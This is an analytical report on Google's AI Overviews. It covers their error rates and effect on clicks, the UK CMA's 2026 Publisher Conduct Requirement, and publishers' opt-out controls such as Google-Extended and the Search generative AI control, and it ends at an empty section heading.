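Half of the trending searches were about sport, and many were just a name or two. Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview on 65% of searches that began with a question word but on fewer than 10% of the others. Hu and colleagues, whose study is at the other end of the table, had picked searches that began with words like "how" and "when". Rates also varied by subject, with AI Overviews appearing on 46% of trending searches about hobbies and leisure, 27% of those about health and 7.5% of those about politics. Google had said that it limits AI Overviews on sensitive topics, but it doesn't publish the rules.

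Google can also change its policy on a subject without telling anyone. Aral and colleagues found AI answers for 1% of Covid searches in 2024 and for 66% of the same searches a year later.

In the spring, the Times reported that Google was giving tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, based on Oumi's error rate and more than 5 trillion searches a year. A 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour, but only if every search produced an AI Overview. If 42% of searches produced one, the figure would be about 22 million, and at the rate for trending searches it would be about 7 million. All three figures also assume that Google makes mistakes on everyday searches as often as it does on SimpleQA, an assumption Google was right to question.

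### What happens to clicks

Most evidence that AI Overviews take visits away from websites comes from comparing searches with and without them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the AI Overview on 1% of visits. The Pew Research Center had published the same 8% and 15% figures in July 2025. Google dismissed Pew's study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. One weakness of such comparisons is that AI Overviews tend to appear on questions that a short text can answer, and people might click less on those searches anyway.

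Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by running an experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group of 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of the people in the two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so few could have changed their behaviour on purpose.

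On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary links to other websites, while people from whom the extension hid it made 0.61. AI Overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38%. The share of searches with no such click was 72% with the AI Overview and 54% without it. On searches that triggered no AI Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension was the only difference between them. A revision in June raised the estimated fall in clicks to 39.8%.

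The 38% applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches in the experiment, the figures imply about 0.53 clicks per search instead of 0.62, a drop of roughly 15%. The drop would be larger if Google showed AI Overviews more often.

The loss of clicks occurred almost entirely when the AI Overview was at the very top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time. Further down, it made no measurable difference. Moving AI Overviews down the page might not restore the clicks, because Google chose the position and may put them lower on searches where people want to visit a website anyway.

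Google had defended the lower number of clicks by arguing that clicks from pages with AI Overviews are of higher quality. The experiment didn't support this claim. According to PPC Land, the revised paper found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people went straight back to the results, how often they left within ten seconds, or how long they stayed on the page. People who had gone two weeks without AI Overviews were as satisfied with Google as the control group and found information just as easily.

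Links inside the AI Overviews did little to make up for the lost visits. Agarwal and Sen reported in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that these links produced about 8% of all clicks. They concluded that letting publishers opt out won't solve the traffic problem by itself, because an AI Overview built from other sites' content would still reduce visits to publishers that had opted out.

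At least half of the pages that AI Overviews linked to also stood to lose advertising income. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on 51% of them, a minimum because they didn't check social media and video platforms. They didn't measure lost traffic or income themselves. Google's own advertising seems to have suffered less. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on sponsored links, though they cautioned that their sample might be too small to detect a modest change.

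The experiment covered only desktop computers, so its results may not hold for phones. In a third group, the extension sent every search to AI Mode. Many participants in this group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat the group's results as exploratory. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search on links to other websites, compared with 0.53 in the control group, and rated their overall satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale.

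## January to June 2026: the UK order on publishers' content

On 3 June 2026, the CMA imposed the Publisher Conduct Requirement on Google. Google must let publishers keep their content out of its AI without leaving Search, and must explain how it credits sources and checks facts. The CMA also considered requiring figures on accuracy, but decided against it.

### From designation to decision

The CMA acted under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets it designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules for that company alone and must be proportionate. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. Google handles 90% of general search queries in the UK,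 according to *The UK digital markets regime in action* by the law firm Kennedys. The CMA said in a press release that designation doesn't imply that Google has acted anti-competitively.

On 28 January 2026, the CMA published a draft requirement on publishers' content and asked for comments. Publishers let Googlebot copy their pages so people can find them in Search, and Google was using the same copies for its AI. The CMA thought publishers had too little choice about the AI use, knew too little about it, and got too little credit when their content appeared in an answer.

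In its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA said it expected publishers to keep more of their traffic and bargain with Google from a stronger position. It also expected readers to find it easier to check where an answer came from, and other AI companies to compete with Google on more equal terms for access to content. The CMA couldn't put a precise value on these benefits but judged them "potentially very large". Google thought the estimates were too high.

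KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, expected the CMA's whole package of proposals to change market shares in search only marginally. It therefore considered the publisher rules more important, because they deal with the effects of Google's power on publishers.

In March, Google announced that it was developing a way for sites to opt out of AI features in Search. The CMA later cited this as a sign that the controls wouldn't be very burdensome to build. On 3 June, it imposed the order, the first conduct requirement under the new regime.

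The order, set out in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, has nine short paragraphs. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain how the CMA interprets them. Google may depart from the notes if it can show that it still complies with the order, so a demand in the order is stronger than one in the notes.

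Publishers anywhere in the world can benefit, but the main duties apply only to answers that Google shows to people in the UK. A newspaper in Toronto can rely on them when Google answers a question from Leeds, but not one from Montreal. The CMA included foreign publishers partly so that a site that opted out wouldn't lose readers to rivals that had no such option. Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google planned to offer the controls globally, which went further than it had to. Google had done so by 1 September, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*.

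### Paragraphs 3 to 5: control over training and grounding

Google must let publishers withhold their content from training and grounding, both for the AI features in Search and for its other AI products, such as the Gemini app. According to the CMA's notes, Google-Extended covers three of these four uses, and a separate control covers grounding in Search.

The January draft hadn't covered training for the AI features in Search. Many publishers objected that Google could then get round an opt-out through fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a particular job. If a recipe site refused grounding, Google could still use its recipes to fine-tune the model that writes the answers. Google replied that it also used these models for other tasks, including ranking, and might become worse at judging the relevance of pages it had to leave out. The CMA sided with the publishers.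 It thought Google could reduce the risk to ranking, and Google later said it didn't expect to need an additional control. Google doesn't have to remove anything already in a model when a publisher opts out.

Paragraph 4 requires Google to let publishers apply the control over grounding in Search to a directory, meaning one section of a site, or to a single page. A magazine could keep its reviews out of AI answers and leave its events listings in. Google said that page-level control would require constant re-crawling, which would burden both Google and publishers, and would make its service inconsistent for users. The CMA had seen no evidence that Google would need to crawl more, and noted that Google already offered similar settings for other purposes. The CMA moved this requirement from the notes into the order itself, but gave Google three extra months to build the page-level control.

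Many publishers wanted even finer choices, with separate controls for training, fine-tuning and grounding. Several also asked to choose between AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google argued that some publishers would be "free-riding" if they could accept grounding outside Search for the traffic but refuse the training that makes the products possible. The CMA rejected the requests for other reasons. It feared that too many controls inside Search would make the choice harder, and it had seen no evidence that Google-Extended needed to be split for uses outside Search. Google can therefore keep treating training and grounding for the Gemini app as a single choice.

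Paragraph 5 forbids Google from getting around an opt-out by obtaining the same content elsewhere, for example by knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. The notes make an exception for open-source datasets of legally obtained content. Many publishers opposed this exception, partly because the legality of some datasets is in dispute. The CMA replied that anyone can use such datasets. This addresses the concern that Google has an advantage over its rivals, but it doesn't help a publisher whose articles are in a dataset, because the opt-out has no effect on that copy.

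### Paragraphs 6 and 7: explanations and data

Under paragraph 6, Google must publish information on how it uses publishers' content for training and grounding, and on the effect and scope of each control. This information must be clear and, as far as possible, user-friendly. The CMA expects it to include each control's purpose, the content it covers and the main exceptions.

Google feared that it would have to reveal the inner workings of its AI to competitors. In response, the CMA let Google leave out commercial information if disclosing it might significantly harm Google's legitimate interests. Google must tell the CMA what it has left out and why, and it can't withhold information merely because knowing it might lead publishers to opt out.

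Google and the CMA agreed that the definition of the controls' scope should be "product-agnostic", describing a type of service instead of naming products. The draft notes also called for a list of the products covered. Google said this was contradictory, and the CMA dropped the list to spare Google frequent minor updates. This leaves publishers to work out from a general description whether a control covers a new product.

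Under paragraph 7, the CMA expects Google to give each publisher its impressions, clicks and click-through rate in AI features, separately from the rest of Search. Publishers most often asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said people increasingly move between the two as one experience, so separate figures wouldn't reflect their behaviour accurately and would be hard to compare over time.

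The CMA settled for combined figures, which can hide large differences between AI Overviews and AI Mode. Suppose a travel site's content appears in AI features 4,000 times in a month and gets 60 clicks, a click-through rate of 1.5%. AI Overviews might account for 3,000 of the impressions and 15 of the clicks, a rate of 0.5%, while AI Mode has a rate of 4.5%. The owner would see only the combined 1.5%. That is enough to decide whether to leave both features together, which is the choice the control offers, but it's less useful to an owner who wants to know which feature sends readers.

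The CMA expects Google to make clicks from AI features identifiable, so that publishers can test Google's claim that these clicks are of higher quality. A site could then check in its own analytics whether these visitors stay longer or subscribe more often. The CMA preferred this to a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own measurements more. It rejected requests for Google to provide data on how often it crawls a page for each purpose and which kinds of query trigger AI answers.

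When Google began to offer the opt-out in June, publishers still lacked some of the data they needed to judge it. Click data for AI features weren't yet available, as Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*.

### Paragraph 8: attribution and factuality

Paragraph 8a requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately, and to give users a clear way to reach it. Google may also consider users' broader experience, "design aesthetics and source diversity".

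The wording is a compromise. The January draft called for "sufficient" attribution, and the draft notes referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Many publishers found this too vague and asked for "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google didn't want any attribution rule. It said it already had good reason to credit its sources and would have more once publishers could opt out. It also said it was inherently difficult to determine which pages had made a significant contribution, and that to comply it might have to show dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources. Google said this would make answers worse and could mean fewer clicks for publishers.

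Google had a reasonable argument against crediting every page, because if forty pages give the same opening date for a bridge, a reader gains nothing from forty links. That argument doesn't justify linking to a page that fails to support the answer, which was the problem Oumi had found in February. The CMA dropped both "sufficient" and "significant contribution" and declined to prescribe a design, but it kept the duty to attribute accurately. The order doesn't specify a minimum number of links, where they must appear or what share of claims the linked pages must support.

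Paragraph 8b requires Google to publish an explanation of the steps it takes on attribution and to "ensure and measure" factuality. According to the notes, the explanation should cover how Google decides which content to credit, how it monitors whether the credits are accurate, and how it deals with factual errors.

The draft notes also mentioned factuality metrics. Google objected that information about factuality was competitively sensitive and would be useful only to people trying to game its systems. The CMA removed the reference to metrics. It accepted that AI answers can't always be completely accurate, and reasoned that publishing figures from Google alone would put the company at a disadvantage, since nobody could compare them with a rival's. It also said it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services.

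Google can comply with this paragraph of the order by describing how it measures accuracy, without publishing the results. The worry about one-sided disclosure is reasonable, but the lack of evidence against Google is a poor reason not to require figures, because such evidence is bound to be scarce while companies keep their measurements private.

A few respondents also wanted publishers to have a complaints process for correcting wrong attributions. The CMA thought this too onerous because Google's index contains billions of websites. It considered the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons useful, despite their limitations, and said that publishers who remained concerned could withdraw the affected content. Withdrawal can be a poor remedy. If Google attributes the wrong opening hours to a museum and the museum withdraws its page, the museum loses its link, and Google may still repeat the wrong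 hours from another site.

### Paragraph 9 and the larger demands

Paragraph 9 bans Google from penalising publishers for opting out, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary results. The ban also covers what people outside the UK see, because the CMA recognised that publishers might fear retaliation in other countries. Under the CMA's notes, a site that opts out shouldn't lose its snippets either. Google may still promote the benefits of staying in and negotiate deals with publishers over their use of the controls.

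The notes are mainly about changes meant to disadvantage sites that opt out. The controls may still have some indirect effects on ranking, according to the notes, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart. For example, if a site opts out in January and falls from third place to ninth in February, its owner can't see why.

Many publishers instead wanted Google to use separate crawlers for Search and for AI. A site could then admit one and block the other, and see from its own server records what each had collected. The CMA agreed that this could be about as effective as better controls, but concluded that it would cost more. Supporters replied that Google already runs several crawlers, but the CMA answered that the others are much smaller. In May 2025 Googlebot made about half of all web crawls, and Google's other crawlers together made less than 8%. The CMA also pointed out that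 someone would still have to check what Google did with the content after collecting it.

Other respondents doubted that any opt-out would give publishers much bargaining power, arguing that AI Overviews are so prominent that many sites would feel unable to leave. Agarwal and Sen also doubted that an opt-out alone would solve the traffic problem. Some publishers therefore wanted Google to ask for consent first, and some asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA kept the opt-out and left copyright policy to the government. It promised to monitor whether publishers were getting fair payment and to bring forward further measures if needed.

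### Dates and compliance

A few respondents thought six months was too long for Google to prepare, because the main control built on existing systems. Google said it could deliver most of the control in that time but would need nine months for the page-level part, and the CMA set the timetable accordingly.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | The CMA imposes the order |
| 3 December 2026 | The order comes into force, except for page-level control |
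| 3 January 2027 | Google's first compliance report is due |
| 3 March 2027 | The requirement for page-level control comes into force |
| 3 July 2027 | The second report is due, with annual reports from July 2028 |
| 10 October 2030 | The order expires, unless the CMA changes or revokes it earlier |

Several publishers asked for an independent audit at the start. Google called this disproportionate and wanted to rely on its own internal processes. The CMA didn't order one, but it can commission an expert report later if it has concerns. For now it depends heavily on what Google tells it. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to name an officer responsible for monitoring compliance, who must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to make sure each report is complete and accurate.

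The reports must include data on how many publishers use each control, the steps Google has taken to test the controls, and the method and results of any audits. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a version without the confidential parts. Neither Google nor the CMA appears to have commented publicly on compliance in the two days after the 3 December deadline.

### How the November pages match the order

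Google published its new pages nine days before the order came into force. They closely match the requirements in paragraphs 6 and 8b. The table lists the CMA's requirements and expectations beside the descriptions and headings that Schwartz reported the day Google published the pages.

| Paragraph | What the CMA asked Google to explain | What Google published on 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | How it uses content for training and grounding | A guide to the difference between training and grounding |
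| 6b | What each control does, with its limits | The same guide, and a new description of what Google-Extended "does and does not cover" |
| 8b(i) | How it chooses which content to credit | "How sources are selected and linked" |
| 8b(i) | How it monitors the accuracy of its credits, and what publishers can do about errors | Sections on accuracy and attribution, and on "troubleshooting and reporting issues" |
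| 8b(ii) | How it ensures and measures factuality, and how it deals with errors | Sections on checks before an answer appears, ongoing evaluation and improvements |

Google's documentation is even closer to a short guide for publishers that the CMA released in August, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The PPA, a trade body, said in *CMA publishes new guidance on Google search conduct requirements* that the guide reflected its feedback. The CMA listed four topics in the guide: how Google selects content for attribution, how it monitors accuracy, how it approaches factuality, and how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution. In the one-sentence summary of its attribution page, Google promises to explain how it chooses links, how it checks that "responses and links are accurate", and what to do about misattributed content. The summary covers all four topics in the same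 order, except that the accuracy of responses comes before the accuracy of links.

Some of the wording also matches the CMA's. Google says it describes Google-Extended with a "product-agnostic approach", using the CMA's term. But Google had endorsed the idea during the consultation, so the phrase alone doesn't show which of them influenced the other. A passage on the display of links is stronger evidence of influence. According to the text that Schwartz quoted, Google's systems balance relevance and quality with "a clear layout" and "a diverse set of helpful sources". Design and source diversity are two of the three considerations that paragraph 8a allows Google to take into account.

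Google also followed the notes on where to put the information. The CMA had suggested Google's documentation for site owners and asked Google to direct publishers there. Both AI guides are on Google Search Central, and Google's optimisation guide now links to the attribution page. The ranking hub, released on the same day, corresponds to a separate order on fair ranking that the CMA imposed on 17 June, according to Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*.

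Neither Google nor the CMA is known to have connected the pages to the order, so the link is an inference, though a strong one. Even with matching headings, the explanations may not be detailed enough to satisfy the CMA. Google's first compliance report should show whether it wrote the pages to comply, because the CMA requires the report to include a copy of every explanation Google published for paragraphs 6 and 8b.

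## 2023 to November 2026: controls over training and AI answers

Site owners could limit some of Google's uses of their content before the UK order required Google to allow it. The oldest controls predate AI Overviews. Google added one for its Gemini products in 2023 and another for AI answers in Search in 2026. Owners who want to keep their normal search listings but stay out of Google's generative AI have to use both newer controls.

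### Snippet controls

Snippet controls limit the text that Google may take from a page and show in its results:

- nosnippet allows no extract at all.
- data-nosnippet marks a passage that Google must leave out of its extracts.
- max-snippet sets the maximum length of an extract in characters.

Owners put nosnippet and max-snippet either in the robots meta tag in the page's code or in the X-Robots-Tag. The server sends the X-Robots-Tag with the file, so it also works for PDFs. Owners put data-nosnippet in the code around the passage itself.

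Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that the company's controls for featured snippets and image previews also apply to AI Overviews. The model writes from snippets, so a page with nosnippet can't ground an AI Overview. If a recipe page hides only its ingredients with data-nosnippet, the model can still use the rest of the page's text.

Nosnippet also removes the extract from a page's ordinary search listing, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* pointed out. A restaurant review, for example, would appear with only its title among competing listings that include extracts. Noindex goes further and removes the page from Search altogether, while blocking Googlebot in robots.txt stops Google from reading a site's pages for any search purpose. Until 2026, Google defended this arrangement by saying that AI is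 "integral to how Search functions".

Snippet controls can also be slow to take effect, because Googlebot has to visit the page again before it sees the change. Google says this can take from several days to several months. Owners can ask for an earlier visit and use a tool in Search Console to see the code that Googlebot received.

Google's public guidance presents snippet controls as limits on what Search shows, but they may do more. *Google's Stance on Publisher Controls in the AI Age*, by the search-analysis software company SISTRIX, examined internal Google documents that became public in competition proceedings. SISTRIX concluded that nosnippet might also keep a page out of training, and that Google didn't want to admit this publicly. Because Google hasn't promised that effect, site owners can't rely on it.

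### Google-Extended, 2023

Google announced Google-Extended in *An update on web publisher controls* on 28 September 2023, less than three months after opening a public discussion about new controls for publishers. Google-Extended let site owners choose whether their content would "help improve Bard and Vertex AI generative APIs". Bard was the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. In August, OpenAI had given sites a way to block its own training crawler.

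Google-Extended is a name that site owners use in robots.txt to control what Google may do with copies of their pages. It isn't a separate crawler. Googlebot and Google's other crawlers fetch the pages as usual, and Google then checks the site's Google-Extended rule. To refuse permission for the whole site, an owner adds two lines to robots.txt, one naming Google-Extended and one disallowing every page. Owners can also write rules for a directory or a single page, so a newspaper could let Gemini use its archive but not this week's reporting. Google generally caches robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so it may take a day to detect a new rule. Because Google-Extended never requests a page, owners can't use their server logs to check whether Google obeys the rule.

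The Decoder's *Here's how to stop Google from using your web content* noted that the 2023 announcement didn't make clear whether Google-Extended stopped Google's chatbot from using a site in its answers or only covered training data. Google later told the UK Parliament that it doesn't use content from sites that block Google-Extended to ground answers in the Gemini app or Vertex AI. In April 2025, Google rewrote its public description of the setting to name both training and grounding.

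Google-Extended has never kept content out of AI Overviews or AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Gary Illyes Interviewed On AI Search, Content & SEO* reports that Illyes, who works on Search at Google, said the Gemini app uses the same Search index as those two products and doesn't fetch live pages. The shared index can confuse site owners, because a page can be in it and ground an AI Overview while Google-Extended keeps that page off limits to the Gemini app.

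Fewer news sites block Google-Extended than block OpenAI's crawler. Rijo cites a Reuters Institute finding that 24% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries blocked Google's AI at the end of 2023, while 48% blocked OpenAI's. The rate for Google was 60% in Germany but only 7% in Poland and Spain. In December 2025, BuzzStream, which sells public relations software, found that 46% of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked Google-Extended and 62% blocked OpenAI's training crawler. The two samples are too different to show a trend, but the gap appears in both. Publishers may block Google less often because they depend on it for readers and don't fully trust its assurance that the setting has no effect on Search.

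### The Search generative AI control, 2026

Google had considered a separate control for grounding long before it offered one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* described an internal list of options that referred to AI Overviews by their trial name, SGE. One option would have let publishers refuse grounding in SGE separately from training. In January 2026, Google product manager Ron Eden wrote that the company was "exploring" an opt-out for AI features in Search. Search Engine Journal noted that he gave no timetable.

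The resulting Search generative AI control reached some UK sites in the first week of June, around the time of the UK order, and every site owner by 31 August. It is in the settings of Search Console and offers three choices, which Google's *Search generative AI control* explains:

1. Include the site. Google can link to its content in AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features and use it to ground answers there. This is the default.
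2. Exclude the site. Google stops both uses.
3. Inherit the choice made for a larger part of the site.

The third choice matters because Search Console organises sites into properties. A property can be a whole domain or only the addresses that begin with a given prefix, such as all the pages in one directory. Google calls the larger property the parent and any property inside it a child. By default, a child uses the setting of the closest parent that has its own, but the child's owner can override it.

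Suppose a newspaper excludes its whole domain, but the editor of the recipes section wants readers from AI answers and sets that section to "include". A baking section inside the recipes section will then follow the recipes setting, not the domain's. Later changes to the domain's setting will affect neither section. Large organisations could easily lose track of such exceptions. In October, Google added a notice for owners of the top-level domain that appears when a child overrides its parent, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*.

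Owners can also leave part of a site in by accident if they exclude only one version of it. The property for addresses that begin with "www" isn't the parent of the one for addresses without it, and the secure and insecure versions of a site are also separate. Setting the control for the whole domain covers every version, unless a child property overrides it.

An exclusion generally takes effect within one or two days, though Google warns that stored copies of some content may last longer. This is much faster than waiting for Googlebot to find a snippet control on every page. The exclusion also does not affect ordinary snippets, so most sites lose far less by using it than by using nosnippet.

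The control doesn't affect training, and Google can still use an excluded site's content to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. The control also doesn't override an owner's choices in Google Ads or Merchant Center, where shops submit their products to Google. For example, if a newspaper sells calendars through Merchant Center, excluding its articles doesn't necessarily withdraw the calendars.

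### A shared signal against training, planned for 2027

A site that objects to AI training in general has to refuse each company separately and update its list as new ones appear. On 30 October 2026, Google said it would adopt a proposal to replace this list with a single instruction in robots.txt. The proposal comes from a working group on AI preferences at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. According to Schwartz's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (2026), Microsoft's search engine Bing also announced its support. Google aims to support the instruction in 2027, but the IETF hasn't adopted it as a standard, and the details may change.

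The signal is meant to express a preference about training, but Google plans to apply it more broadly. John Mueller, who works with site owners for Google, wrote that if a site opts out with the signal and has no separate rule for Google-Extended, Google will treat the site as having disallowed Google-Extended. Because Google-Extended also covers grounding in the Gemini app, the site will also lose its place in Gemini's answers.

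This creates a problem for a local newspaper that doesn't want its articles used to train AI models but would welcome readers from Gemini. If it uses the shared signal alone, Google will stop using its pages to ground the Gemini app's answers. Mueller suggests explicitly allowing Google-Extended, which makes the site eligible for links and clicks in Gemini again. But Google-Extended is a single permission for both grounding and training, so the newspaper would apparently be allowing Google to train on its content too. The signal would still stop training by other companies that honour it.

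Google said the plan responded to calls from publishers, civil society groups and regulators for an easier way to refuse training. The signal will save site owners work, especially if many AI companies adopt it. It won't keep a site out of AI Overviews, and it works only with companies that choose to obey it.

### What the pages of 24 November clarified

By November, the rules for site owners were spread across several documents. Google had begun to consolidate them on 21 October, when it added the snippet controls and the Search generative AI control to its general page on what sites share with Search, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc*. The guide of 24 November explained which controls affect training and which affect grounding. To stop grounding, owners need the Search generative AI control for AI answers in Search and Google-Extended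 for the Gemini app. For both products, Google directs owners to Google-Extended to opt out of training.

The old description of Google-Extended, which named only the Gemini app and Vertex AI, didn't quite match that advice. According to Illyes, AI Overviews and AI Mode use a customised version of Gemini, so a site owner could reasonably have wondered whether Google-Extended also covered the training that customised it. The new wording names no products, so it no longer implies that Google-Extended applies only to those two.

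Schwartz reported the assurance that using Google-Extended neither removes a site from Search nor affects its ranking. Google had said much the same in its documentation since 2024, and since April 2025 it had specifically ruled out using Google-Extended as a ranking signal.

About a week later, Google removed its older guide to AI features and moved the advice on controls into its optimisation guide. Schwartz (2026) reported this change and new Search Console data on clicks and click-through rates in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*.

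Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) describes a 30 November setting that applies to users' own search history, not publishers' pages.

### One news site, each control in turn

The table shows what Google could do with a news site's pages under each control, assuming the site had no other restrictions in place. It is based on Google's documentation and announcements. "Unclear" means that the answer isn't clear from those sources.

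| Control | Appear in ordinary results? | Ground AI Overviews? | Ground the Gemini app? | Train models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| nosnippet on every page | Yes, without an extract | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| data-nosnippet on some passages | Yes, without those passages in the extract | Yes, from the remaining text | Unclear for the marked passages | Unclear for the marked passages |
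| max-snippet of 50 characters | Yes, with a short extract | Yes, from a short extract | Unclear whether the limit applies | Unclear whether the limit applies |
| noindex on every page | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Google-Extended disallowed | Yes | Yes | No | Not future Gemini models; unclear for other Search systems |
| Search generative AI control set to exclude | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared training signal (planned for 2027) | Yes | Yes | No, unless the site allows Google-Extended | As for Google-Extended |

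A site that disallows Google-Extended and also excludes itself with the Search control keeps its ordinary listings and stays out of AI Overviews, the Gemini app and the training of future Gemini models. A publisher needs both controls for this, because its articles may still appear in AI Overviews if it uses only Google-Extended, and they are still available for training if it uses only the Search control.

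Most of the unclear cells for training are for controls that Google designed for other purposes. Googlebot has to read a page to find a noindex or nosnippet instruction, so Google has a copy of the text even if it can't show it. Google's public guidance for these controls doesn't rule out training on that copy. The remaining doubt about Google-Extended is narrower. Google uses models to rank results and understand language as well as to write answers, and it reserves the right on the help page to use content for Search as a whole.

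### What the controls can't undo

Google-Extended doesn't affect what a model has already learned. Even a publisher that blocked it on the day of its announcement had no control over any copy that Google had used for training before then.

The controls also apply to whole sites, not individual pieces of writing. If a news agency's story appears on 50 newspaper sites and one newspaper opts out, Google can still use the other 49 copies. It can also still use a forum post that repeats the article's main points. Datasets are another way for Google to obtain a site's writing, and the UK order also leaves this route partly open. In a US lawsuit, Penske Media alleged that C4, a dataset made from a public archive of web pages, supplied 12.5% of the training data for LaMDA, an earlier Google language model.

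BuzzStream found that 92.3% of top news sites that refused Google-Extended still appeared as sources in AI answers. It counted answers from Gemini, ChatGPT, AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Google-Extended applies only to Gemini among these. A site that refuses it can still appear in the other three, so the figure doesn't show that Google ignores the setting.

Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers University and Ron Berman of the Wharton School found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks. They counted Google-Extended as an AI crawler along with other companies' crawlers, so publishers can't use the result to predict the effect of refusing Google-Extended alone.

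Leaving the AI answers in Search has a more obvious drawback, because a site gives up every link in them. Google said in June that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion. For example, a site that gets 10,000 clicks a month from Google, 800 of them from links in AI answers, would lose those 800 if it opted out. It would get some of them back if people who no longer saw its link in the AI answer clicked its ordinary listing instead, but AI Overviews built from other sites would still reduce clicks on that listing, as Agarwal and Sen argued. An owner can see the 800 clicks in the new data but can't tell from it how many the site would get back.

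Payment could change this calculation, but the known sums are small. Google pays some publishers for their content in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini through a pilot scheme. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, cited a report by The Information that about 100 publishers were receiving roughly 0.1% of their advertising revenue. At that rate, a publisher earning $20 million a year from advertising would get $20,000.

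### Demands outside the UK

Publishers elsewhere have also asked courts and regulators for more control, and often for payment. Google generally responds that its AI features help people find websites and that publishers already have a choice. In a June paper on AI governance, it argued that training on the public web should remain fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* that Google pointed to its opt-out controls, its handling of takedown requests and its paid deals for specialised content. Fair use is a defence to copyright claims, but the main cases against AI Overviews rest on competition law.

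Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in Washington in September 2025. It argued that Google had used its dominance to force publishers to trade content for visits, then broke the bargain by answering questions on its own page. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case about a year later. As Rijo (2026) reported in *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit*, Mehta found that the publishers hadn't identified any promise by Google to supply a specific amount of traffic, and wrote that an expectation didn't amount to an agreement.

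Google clearly won on that theory, but Mehta didn't endorse how it uses publishers' work. He acknowledged the consequences for journalists and others whose content Google "takes and repurposes without compensation", and he didn't decide whether AI Overviews reduce traffic. Publishers without a written agreement will find it hard to bring the same claim again, which leaves them more dependent on regulators and new laws.

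The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025. Publishers had already complained to the Commission that Google was "misusing web content" for AI Overviews, causing them to lose traffic, readers and revenue, according to PYMNTS. The investigation could lead to binding changes or fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

Five French publishing organisations added a complaint on 29 October 2026, after AI Overviews reached France on 22 July. Their members include magazines, trade publications and independent news sites. They said Google used their content for features that could replace visits to their sites, without giving them transparency or "effective control". Rijo (2026) noted in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that they hadn't published the complaint and that their statement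 contained no traffic figures.

The charge that publishers lack effective control is harder to assess than it was in July. Google finished releasing the Search control worldwide almost six weeks after the French launch, so some French sites may not have had it at first, but all of them had it by the time of the complaint. The publishers' case is now stronger if they mean that a site can leave AI answers but can't avoid competition from them.

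Turkey has gone further than the EU so far. Its Competition Board adopted an interim order against Google on 8 October 2026. The Turkish Competition Authority's *Investigation Launched and Interim Measures Introduced on Google* (2026) announced the order and a full investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode on 2 November. The authority said it had found strong grounds to suspect discriminatory and exploitative practices towards news publishers, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Google'ın yapay zekâ hizmetlerine soruşturma! Rekabet Kurulundan geçici tedbir kararı* (2026).

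*Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, while the investigation continues, Google must not discriminate among news publishers in Turkey and must offer them terms that reflect the economic value of their content. Google must also let them decide on AI use of that content without harm to their visibility or indexing elsewhere on Google. The announcement included no deadline or technical method.

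Google may already meet much of the third duty, because the Search control was available worldwide before the Board acted and Google says it doesn't affect ordinary ranking. The duty on economic value goes beyond anything in the UK order. The duty not to discriminate could also affect payments. The Board's preliminary inquiry examined whether Google treated news publishers differently when selecting or licensing content for AI answers, and paying only some publishers would raise that question.

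## 24 November 2026: how links are selected

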